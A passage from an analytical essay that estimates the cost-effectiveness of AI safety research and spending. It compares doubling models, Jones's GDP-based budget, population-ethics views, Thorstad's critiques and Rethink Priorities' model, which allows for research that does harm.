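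Those beliefs have to be fairly confident, however, which is the best point in both Taylor's argument and Hazem's. A student who gives even odds to 0.5% and 5% per doubling has to average the two results. The average is $3.7M, and most of it comes from the 5% case. Sceptics therefore have to rule out the high figures, because being unsure about them still leaves the expected value well above the low estimate.

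The same reasoning makes it hard to call any of these results a lower bound. They would be lower bounds only if every input were at its low end, and the 5%, the 30% and the decision to count future generations are not. Michael Dickens also pointed out that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, in which case the research could have negative value.

### Giving to AI safety instead

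Hazem's comparison with GiveWell is easy to misread. McAleese, who had compiled the headcount Hazem used, commented that he had previously assumed a researcher earning $50,000 a year did about as much good as someone donating $50,000 a year. He took the post as a reason to favour research over donating to the field. Another reader pointed out that the post compared research with donations to GiveWell's charities, not to AI safety.

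McAleese's old assumption was close to what the model implies. The graduate's 1.7 adjusted researcher-years, with a counterfactual share of 30%, add 0.51 of an average researcher-year to the field. At $200,000 per researcher-year, a donor could fund that with $102,000, or $28,000 a year for 3.6 years. If only 30% of the donor's money is additional too, the donor would have to give $94,000 a year. The size of the risk and the number of people at stake don't change this comparison, since they affect the researcher and the donor equally.

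So a successful entrepreneur could match the career's impact with a small fraction of the $5.1M that Hazem thought necessary, by giving to a different cause. Several commenters suggested comparing the career with donations to AI safety. Hazem replied that he had chosen GiveWell to persuade people who care about global poverty and doubt that AI is dangerous, and that donations to AI safety would hardly impress them. That makes sense as persuasion, but it was the wrong comparison for his own choice between research and entrepreneurship.

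Money is a weaker substitute for people when organisations can't find enough good researchers. At $1M per researcher-year, roughly what Resolution might spend, the donor would need to give about $140,000 a year. A graduate who is likely to become one of the scarce experienced researchers should also count the years after 2033, in case AGI arrives after that.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody knows how effective this work is, and that people early in their careers should therefore consider earning money to give away, or a "meta" career supporting other people's efforts to do good. Not knowing how large the benefit is doesn't by itself make research a worse choice. But the calculation above gives a better reason to take earning to give seriously, because when the evidence changes, a donor can redirect money more easily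 than a researcher can switch methods after spending four years on one.

Hazem thought that the same calculator could also work for pandemics and nuclear war. That would force its users to be consistent, because anyone who claimed a high risk from pandemics would have to include that risk in the non-AI risk in the AI calculation. He would act on a comparison between causes only if they differed by about fivefold or more. That threshold is optimistic, because one wrong citation made a 33-fold difference in the model.

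### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors to global health can use GiveWell's spreadsheet, which has numbers checked by its staff. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anything similar existed for AI safety. He wanted estimates such as a 0.01 to 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction by 2035 from giving $10M to a certain organisation. Several grantmakers replied that nobody publishes such estimates regularly, and gave different reasons.

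Dickens thought that estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour were impossible. He thought rough estimates were possible, but the analyst would have to make up the most important inputs, readers would disagree with those inputs, and different ones would give completely different results. He still considered rough estimates underrated, because they would at least show donors what they have to believe for a grant to be worthwhile.

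Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates in AI safety go out of date quickly. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its usefulness after an election. GiveWell can rely on slow studies because malaria changes more slowly. One study it uses took eight years from start to publication, nearly three times as long as ChatGPT had existed when Zabel wrote.

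In September 2025, she also thought too few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates to justify the work. Wealth from AI companies' share sales may since have created many more such donors, so this part of her argument is probably weaker now.

Incentives are another obstacle. Austin, of Manifund, noted that the largest funders gain little by publishing their analyses, since they will get their money anyway and publication invites criticism. Longview, for example, uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but smaller donors don't see them. The field is also small enough for opinions to travel by word of mouth. Evaluators would have to criticise people they meet regularly, and few people are both skilled and thick-skinned enough to do that.

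The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested a more modest approach, in which an evaluator could describe a few common worldviews and estimate what an extra $1M would achieve under each. This would be more practical than Trazzi's request, because many of the disagreements cancel when a donor compares two AI safety groups. If both groups work on the same part of the problem, the total risk and the number of people at stake multiply both results equally, so the donor only needs to know which group adds more useful work per dollar. These factors don't cancel when the donor compares a technical group with a campaign for a treaty, because each addresses a different part of the risk. The evaluator would then need a separate answer for each worldview.

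The few public attempts suggest that even the simplest inputs need checking. Nuño Sempere built some cost-effectiveness models in 2021. Dickens later made a rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark for AI and animal welfare, and offered it to Trazzi as an example of what to expect. A reader replied that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Manifund has published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but as of April 2026 it had no others planned. Videos are unusually easy to assess because anyone can look up how many people watched them, though not what the viewers did afterwards.

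## Charles Jones's estimate of what a country should spend

A government can ask how much to spend on AI risk in total without first deciding which research groups to fund. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated this total from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies already use to judge rules on road safety and pollution.

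The value of a statistical life comes from what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 workers each want another $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they want $10M for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10M, roughly the figure the agencies use.

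Jones applied this to a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. One percent of $10M is $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones says it has to be adjusted for how well the spending works.

He also compared AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the disease. Jones claims only that people have recently accepted a large cost to avoid a risk of this size. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

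### How spending lowers the risk in the model

Jones assumes that spending can remove part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
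| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | | $10M | $5M to $15M |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar of consumption people give up is worth as much as the lives it is expected to save. Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

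He then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. Without counting future generations, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Spending is worth nothing in the model when the risk is low or when money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate rule, which is to spend nothing if

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

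where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. In the baseline this is 0.6, because Jones reduces the $10M to allow for people being ten years older when the danger arrives and for discounting. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If ξ or φ were a fifth as large, it would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The same goes for a starting risk of 0.1%. Small budgets are rare, with fewer than 2% of the runs falling between zero and 1% of GDP.

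The best budget can shrink as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP. It rises to 15.8% if the same spending would remove 50% of that risk, but falls to 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because the country then needs less money to remove most of the risk it can.

### Years and decades

The baseline results are inconsistent. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The country would be paying about four times what the benefit is worth.

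The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but it values a life in single years of consumption, which makes lives count for ten times as much as they should. Correcting this has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's own results provide the corrected answers:

| Risk with no spending | Best budget as published | Best budget with matching units |
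|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | Zero |
| 1% | 15.8% | Zero |
| 5% | | 8.3% |
| 10% | | 15.8% |

A simpler calculation gives the same result for a 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000 and lower their risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. With Jones's other baseline inputs, any spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of his simulations, or in about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

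Jones used the same figures in slides from August 2025. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported them in January 2026, along with Jones's view that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action, though it doesn't under his baseline assumption about how effective spending is. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers can still defend a budget of several percent of GDP. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can also defend large spending if they think it reduces risk much more effectively than Jones assumes. If a year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk, for example, the best budget would be about 1.4% of GDP.

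### A price for removing all the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached even larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. They imagine a world where AI has taken over the main decisions and the economy grows much faster than it does now. They calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner in that world would give up every year forever to be certain that the AI never causes human extinction.

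The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, if the economy grows at 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%. In the low-risk case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening immediately and a further 1% chance of happening after 50 years. The planner would then give up 25% of consumption at the same growth and discount rates, and at least 12% under every combination of rates tested.

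These shares sound less extreme when consumption is growing quickly. If it grows at 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it forever delays each standard of living by about a year.

The result supports Jones's estimate less than it appears to. His optimal budget depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which Growiec and Prettner don't model. They calculate the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which no one can currently buy. Their planner also values an endless and increasingly rich future, while Jones's baseline includes only the remaining lives of people alive today.

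Growiec and Prettner connect the low-risk case with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01%. But their risk of about 2% applies only once AI has taken over, and their illustrative numbers for LeCun's view put the chance of a takeover at 0.5%. Allowing for that chance would cut the 25% to about 0.14% of consumption.

The value they place on being alive also raises the price. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. If subsistence costs $500 a year, the lowest price in their low-risk case falls from 12% to 6%.

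### From a national budget to the next project

At 1% of GDP, the United States would spend about $310 billion a year on AI risk, around 170 times what the main funders expect to give in 2026. This gap might seem to imply that almost any safety project is a bargain. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) drew a similar conclusion about the field as a whole (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten).

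But someone could accept Jones's whole argument and still think that independent research should get none of the money, because his budget isn't specifically for research. He asks whether the best use would be to slow down, to concentrate on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine, or to do safety research. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was mostly economic activity that people gave up, and the AI equivalent might be profits lost by slowing development. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $310 billion would pay for 1.5 million researchers for a year, in a field where McAleese counted 1,100.

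Even if all of the spending were for research, the model couldn't show that the next project is any good, because Jones assumed a value for how effective spending is rather than measuring it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and worried that $100 billion a year from a careless government might leave the world worse off than spending nothing.

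In Jones's model, the first billion dollars removes almost exactly as much risk as the hundredth billion, so work on a problem is no more valuable when the problem is neglected. In the doubling model, the first billion removes far more risk than the hundredth.

The next table shows how much of a 1% risk another $1M would remove under four assumptions. The two doubling rows are based on the field having spent $3.5 billion so far, which is about right if funding grew by 50% a year before 2026. Shulman and Thornley's figure is an average for a large package of projects against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

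| Assumption | Risk removed by $1M, in billionths | Worth it at $10M per American life? | Better than $5,000 per life anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline curve | 0.11 | No | No |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5% of the risk per doubling | 21 | Yes | No, but close |
| 5% of the risk per doubling | 210 | Yes | Yes |

The first test is for a government that values an American life at $10M. By that standard, $1M has to save a tenth of an American life in expectation, which among 330 million people means lowering the probability that everyone dies by 0.3 in a billion. The second test is for a donor who could instead give to global health, where $1M saves 200 people at $5,000 per life. To match that, a project that protects all 8 billion people has to lower the probability by 25 in a billion.

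The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,900, even though both assume the same risk and value of a life. The bottom row still supports a large national budget. If each doubling of spending removes 5% of the risk, spending remains worthwhile until the total reaches about $1.1 trillion, or a third of 1% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones called about that much, $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify". Two people can therefore agree on the budget for different reasons and still disagree widely about what the next $1M would do.

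### Ten million dollars or five thousand

Midtermist12, replying to Impatient_Longtermist, objected to the $10M value of life in Jones's test. If GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, a project that only just passes the test costs 2,000 times as much per life. A $10M threshold justifies many things, including nearly any health programme that works, and a donor can't use it to choose among them.

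Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use these values and usually count only their own citizens. This is a good reply for public spending. If the Department of Transportation will pay about $12M to save a statistical life on the roads, it is inconsistent for the government to refuse $2M to save one from a catastrophe. Money a government doesn't spend on AI risk is also unlikely to go to malaria nets abroad.

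Shulman and Thornley begin such an analysis with a list of projects. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so lowering its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7M per life, the bottom of the department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, well above the projects' $400 billion cost. They don't derive the 0.1 points from evidence about each project either, but ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and argue that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

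The reply doesn't help a private donor or someone choosing a career, who can act on the $5,000 figure and needs to know whether a particular project does better. It also doesn't establish how much of the public money should go to AI. Most of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's list is for items such as advanced protective equipment, vaccine prototypes and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. One percent of GDP over the same period would be about $3.1 trillion, more than 300 times as much.

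## How much future generations change the estimate

Any estimate of cost per life depends on which people it counts. Jones's first results left out people not yet born, while Hazem counted 90 billion people as at stake. The effect of this choice is easiest to see by holding the risk reduction from the research fixed and changing only the number of people.

The disagreement belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with creating people. On the total view, a happy life that begins in the year 3000 is worth as much as one already under way, so extinction would destroy the value of every life that could have followed. A person-affecting view considers only how things go for people who will exist anyway, and holds that nobody loses anything by never being born.

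### Only the people already here

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what preventing extinction is worth if only existing people count. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If they had all died then, they would have lost an average of about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

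Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposed that spending $1 billion in a year lowers that year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.0001 to 0.000099. He took the hundredth from a paper on biosecurity, so it isn't evidence about AI. These inputs give 247,000 life-years for $1 billion, or about $4,000 per life-year. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported a mean of $9,200 per life-year and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

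The mean is oddly high given that he also reported an expected gain of 330,000 life-years, which works out at $3,000 each. He probably averaged the cost per life-year over many simulated cases. Suppose $1 billion saves 100,000 life-years in half the cases and 900,000 in the other half. The costs per life-year are $10,000 and $1,100, which average about $5,600. But a donor needs the cost per expected life-year, which is $2,000 because the money saves 500,000 life-years on average.

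Even $3,000 per life-year is far more than the cost of bed nets, which is about $70 per life-year if a net programme saves a child for $4,000 and the child lives another 58 years. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction is probably not the best buy on a person-affecting view, but that it compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care. He thought it a mistake to dismiss the work just because one rejects the total view.

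People who count the same lives can still disagree widely about the cost of saving them. One commenter assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and thought $1 billion of safety research could remove a hundredth of that risk, which comes to $125 per life. Another had worked on a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lower the risk by one percentage point. The model's estimate was about £2 per year of healthy life, though the commenter later thought the true figure should be at least ten to a hundred times higher.

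Person-affecting views also differ. If only people now alive count, the same protection is worth less the later it comes, because fewer of them will still be alive. This favours work on near-term dangers. Other versions count anyone who will exist whatever we do, so planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong. Carl Shulman objected that almost anything we do changes who is conceived later. No particular people are bound to exist in a thousand years, so such a view would have to be based on the size of the population instead of on individuals.

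### A trillion lives for $100

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the effects that matter most in our most important decisions are those more than about a century away. They test this by comparing bed nets, which they say save a life for about $4,000, with several ways of protecting the future.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The money therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The rest depends on how many people are still to come:

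| Estimate | Future people | One set of beliefs that would give this number | Lives saved by $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | A 1-in-1,000 chance of settling the solar system | 1 trillion | A ten-billionth of a dollar |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A 1-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 million | A hundredth of a cent |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | A million more years on Earth, with 10 billion lives a century | 100 | $1 |

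If the same $1 billion protected only the 8 billion people now alive, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, making AI safety about a third as cost-effective as bed nets. On the restricted estimate, it is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets, even though both estimates assume the research has the same effect. Hazem's figure of 90 billion people gives a cost in between, at about $1,100 per life.

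Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their figures for AI. Their estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk is cautious compared with the doubling model if each doubling of spending removes 5%. In that case, if the field has already spent $3.5 billion, another $1 billion removes 1.8%. At 0.5% per doubling, it removes only 0.18%. They say that neglectedness is crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the largest foundation in the field was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk, so $1 billion was more than three decades of its grants. It is now about six months of what the main funders expect to give.

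Their argument depends more on AI than it first seems to. They also estimate the cost-effectiveness of two other kinds of spending that are still available, finding the remaining large asteroids and preparing for pandemics. Both beat bed nets on the main and low estimates, but not on the restricted one. Only spending on AI safety beats bed nets on all three estimates, and the evidence that it works is weaker than for the other two.

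*against longtermism* objects that anyone could use this reasoning to take money away from any charity by adjusting the numbers. This is a fair objection to the main estimate. With 10²⁴ people at stake, $1 billion would match the same spending on bed nets if it lowered the risk by one part in four quintillion, and no evidence could confirm or rule out an effect that small. The restricted estimate is less vulnerable because it requires a larger effect, about one part in 400 million.

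### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable. He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century that humanity survives is worth v, each century has the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value.

Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, which are again worth W. So

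W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of one century, compared with 99v if the risk is 1%. With ten billion lives a century, 4v is 40 billion lives, while the restricted estimate is 100 trillion.

Surviving this century is worth v + W, which simplifies to v/r. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when it is 1%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × r × v/r = fv, whatever the risk is, so even removing all of it would be worth only v, the value of one century.

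This shrinks the advantage of AI safety without eliminating it. If $1 billion still lowers the risk by one in 100,000, it saves a life for $2,000 when every century has a 20% risk, and for $100 when every century has a 1% risk. AI safety then beats bed nets by a factor of 2 or 40 instead of 4,000. In the doubling model, research removes a fraction of the risk, so pessimism about AI doesn't reduce the value of that research. With 5% per doubling and 5,600 researcher-years so far, the next researcher-year removes 0.0013% of the risk. If all the risk comes from AI, that is worth about 130,000 lives at any level of r. *High risk, low reward* grants that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but disputes the claim that the value is astronomical.

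### One century or all of them

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), a journal article first released as the working paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), traces the large numbers to specific errors. One is treating a lower risk in this century as a lower risk over the whole future.

Nick Bostrom imagined a billion more years on Earth with 10¹⁶ lives, and said that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This is right if humanity, having survived this danger, is sure to last the full billion years. But to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, which is ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. People alive now can reduce the risk over the next century or two, but have little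 influence over it in the millions of centuries after that.

Greaves and MacAskill's numbers are better than this because they are meant as expected values that already allow for later extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets 10¹⁴ expected future lives from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion lives a century. But if the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The estimate therefore has to assume at least a small chance that the risk falls almost to zero.

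The second error is to ignore other dangers. In one model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk from biological catastrophes by 1% costs $18 to $50 per life-year saved. Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, which raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme lowers the risk only in the century when it runs, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

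The effects of some AI safety work may last longer than that. Unlike a test of this year's model, a training method that stays useful could lower the risk in later centuries. But a lasting reduction helps less than one might expect when the risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in this century alone is worth 0.1v, and cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth 0.56v.

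The third error is to assume that the population will be as large as the planet, or the galaxy, can support. Birth rates have been falling for decades. In one projection that Thorstad cites, the average settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no extinction. Adding the 8 billion now alive to the top of that range gives a cost of about $2,600 per life. Projections over centuries are very uncertain. Conscious AI systems, if they are possible, might also multiply without any of the reasons people have for wanting small families, in which case most of the lives at stake might not be human.

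### Whether the danger passes

The usual answer to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay high. On this view, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power, and if it survives this "time of perils" it will be fairly safe. *High risk, low reward* calculates what this does to the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century:

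| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

With no safe period, the value is 0.1v. Assuming that a safe period follows the time of perils can increase it more than a thousandfold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't reach the safe period, so making that period even safer adds almost nothing.

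Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a drop in risk. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Others hope that richer societies will spend more on safety. The economic model behind that hope treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from new technology, which may keep producing new dangers. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

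He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by putting a single system in charge of managing the other risks. This is the most important case for AI safety. Hazem assumed that AI will either solve the problem or kill everyone, and if that is right, the dangerous period may end within decades. Constant risk is a poor description of a danger that comes mainly from one transition. But a system powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe could also keep a dictator in power forever, and such a future might not be worth much even if it were safe. Greaves and MacAskill count permanent dictatorship among the main long-term dangers of AI.

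Uncertainty about the risk favours the longtermists, because one has to be confident that the risk will stay high to get a low value for survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives the example of two economists. Nicholas Stern put the yearly risk of extinction at 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought that was at least ten times too high. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century, which makes survival worth 10.5v, while a tenth of that yearly risk makes it worth about 100v. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should value survival at about 55v, the same as for a constant risk of 1.8% per century.

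### Whether the future is worth having

A long future is valuable only if the lives in it are good on the whole. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 30% chance of a bad one worth −2, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is then 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, a tenth of what it would be if a good future were certain. If the bad future is worth −3, the expected value is −0.2, and preventing extinction does more harm than good in expectation.

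A commenter on Lewis's post made a similar point about animals. There are vastly more wild and farmed animals than people, and if most of the animals' lives are bad, human lives may be a minor part of the total. Lewis answered that most people in surveys call themselves happy, and that human extinction might leave wild animals suffering for another 100 million years. He accepted that even the sign of such estimates could easily change. On some person-affecting views, future generations can only count against survival, because bad lives are a reason not to create people but good lives are not a reason to create them.

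These considerations reduce the value of some safety work more than others. After a takeover, an AI could create huge numbers of other minds to pursue its goals. Suppose a good human future is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0, so preventing extinction gains 1. If the AI's minds suffer and their future is worth −0.5, preventing the takeover gains 1.5. If they live fairly well and their future is worth 0.4, it gains only 0.6. Someone who is pessimistic about the future therefore has reason to prefer work that improves it over work that only keeps people alive.

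Human survival might also matter less if aliens would eventually settle the same parts of space after humanity died out. If they reached 84% of the resources and used them 90% as well, they would recover about three quarters of the value, and only the remaining quarter would be lost. But an AI that wiped out humanity, spread through space and created nothing of value would take those resources from the aliens too, so the argument doesn't reduce the value of preventing that outcome. Nobody has any evidence about how well aliens would use a galaxy, and the argument matters only to estimates that depend on settling space.

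### The case for and against averaging

One way to combine these results is to multiply each by the probability that the view behind it is correct, and add the products. For factual questions, such as whether the risk will fall, this is ordinary expected value. There is a good argument for treating moral questions the same way. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that future people matter as much as present ones shouldn't act as if the chance were zero, just as a builder shouldn't ignore a 30% chance that a bridge will collapse.

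The largest population estimate dominates the expected total almost regardless of its probability. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to that total, so the other scenarios hardly matter. When they combined estimates of pandemic risk, they used the geometric mean because the highest estimate would have dominated the ordinary average. The geometric mean of 8 billion and 10²⁴ is about 9 × 10¹⁶, which is less extreme. But it is no better justified as a guide to action, and it doesn't work if any estimate is zero or negative. Some people prefer to give very small probabilities less weight.

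Moral views also lack a common unit. An average assumes that a life saved on the person-affecting view is worth the same as a life created on the total view, which is part of what they disagree about. One alternative is to give the best option on each view a score of 1 before averaging. Suppose a donor with $1 billion is choosing between bed nets, which save 250,000 lives, and AI research, which saves 80,000 if only present people count and a billion on the restricted estimate:

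| Method | How sure of the person-affecting view the donor must be to choose bed nets |
|---|---|
| Average the number of lives | 99.98% |
| Score each view's best option as 1, then average | 60% |

The donor's beliefs about AI are the same in both rows. Scoring stops one view from overwhelming the other, but it leaves out how much more is at stake on the total view, and adding another option to the list can change the scores.

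Lewis mentions a third approach, a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to its probability. The members could divide the money or trade votes. He notes that person-affecting members would think work to prevent extinction is good, even if not the best option, so they shouldn't be hard to win over. The approach resembles how people often compromise in practice, but it doesn't produce a single estimate, and nobody has settled the rules for bargaining.

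### Results for each view

Since no method of averaging is clearly right, an estimate is more useful if it reports the result under each view and lets readers see where their decision changes. The following table does this for AI research and bed nets. Its last column shows how much risk $1M has to remove to save as many lives as $1M of nets:

| What is at stake | Lives | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 0.001 points | Risk that $1M must remove to match bed nets, in billionths |
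|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | $12,500 | 31 |
| Low birth rates, no other catastrophe | 38 billion | $2,600 | 6.6 |
| 20% risk every century | 50 billion | $2,000 | 5 |
| 1% risk every century | 1 trillion | $100 | 0.25 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 100 trillion | $1 | 0.0025 |

For a 1% risk, $1M removes 210 billionths in the doubling model at 5% per doubling, which is enough for research to beat bed nets in every row. A donor who accepts that figure doesn't need to decide whether future people count, as long as the future isn't bad on the whole. At 0.5% per doubling, $1M removes 21 billionths, which is enough in every row except the first. With Jones's baseline curve, it removes 0.11 billionths, and only the restricted estimate favours research.

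Many decisions are the same under all of these views, including the choice between two groups that reduce the same risk. Research that reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points for $1 billion also easily passes the government's $10M test, because it costs about $300,000 per life even if only Americans now alive count.

However, large stakes don't by themselves justify a large budget. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism and leave open whether society should invest far more in the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure their conclusion would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to protecting the future.

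## Rethink Priorities' model and the chance that research does harm

Counting future generations makes AI safety research more valuable only if the research lowers existential risk, as most of the estimates so far assume. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a model that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model allows for projects that raise existential risk instead of lowering it.

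### The entry for a small AI project

The model is a web tool in which users enter a range for each uncertain quantity. It draws 150,000 sets of values at random and calculates a result for each. For a project meant to reduce existential risk, each draw also randomly determines whether the project has any effect and whether that effect is good. In nearly all draws, the project changes nothing. In a few it prevents extinction, and in even fewer it causes an extinction that would not have happened otherwise.

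One of the ready-made entries is a small project on AI misalignment. In an April 2026 comment on Hazem's post, Mo Putera gave its default settings as a 96.4% chance of no effect, a 70% chance that any effect is good, and a 30% rise in the probability of extinction if the effect is bad. Rethink Priorities' own overview says that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk by default, but it doesn't give these percentages.

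The 30% is relative to the size of the good effect, so a failure does 30% as much harm as a success does good. In the forum discussion of *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a user quoted a success as cutting absolute existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055, or at most 0.0055 percentage points. The 30% is easy to misread as a relative increase in total risk. If total risk were 10%, a failure would then add three percentage points, over 500 times the largest benefit in that range.

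With these defaults, the project has a 3.6% × 70% = 2.52% chance of doing good and a 1.08% chance of doing harm. Taking the middle of the quoted range, 0.000028, as the size of a success gives

- expected benefit: 0.0252 × 0.000028 = 0.71 in a million
- expected harm: 0.0108 × 0.3 × 0.000028 = 0.09 in a million

The net reduction in risk is about 0.6 in a million, roughly half the reduction the doubling model gives for one researcher-year when the risk is 10%. Whether that is good value depends on the project's cost.

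Effects this small are hard to simulate. On these figures, a run of 150,000 draws would have about a one in ten chance of including an extinction that the project prevented, and about a one in seventy chance of including one that it caused. Rethink Priorities found that its results for existential risk switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

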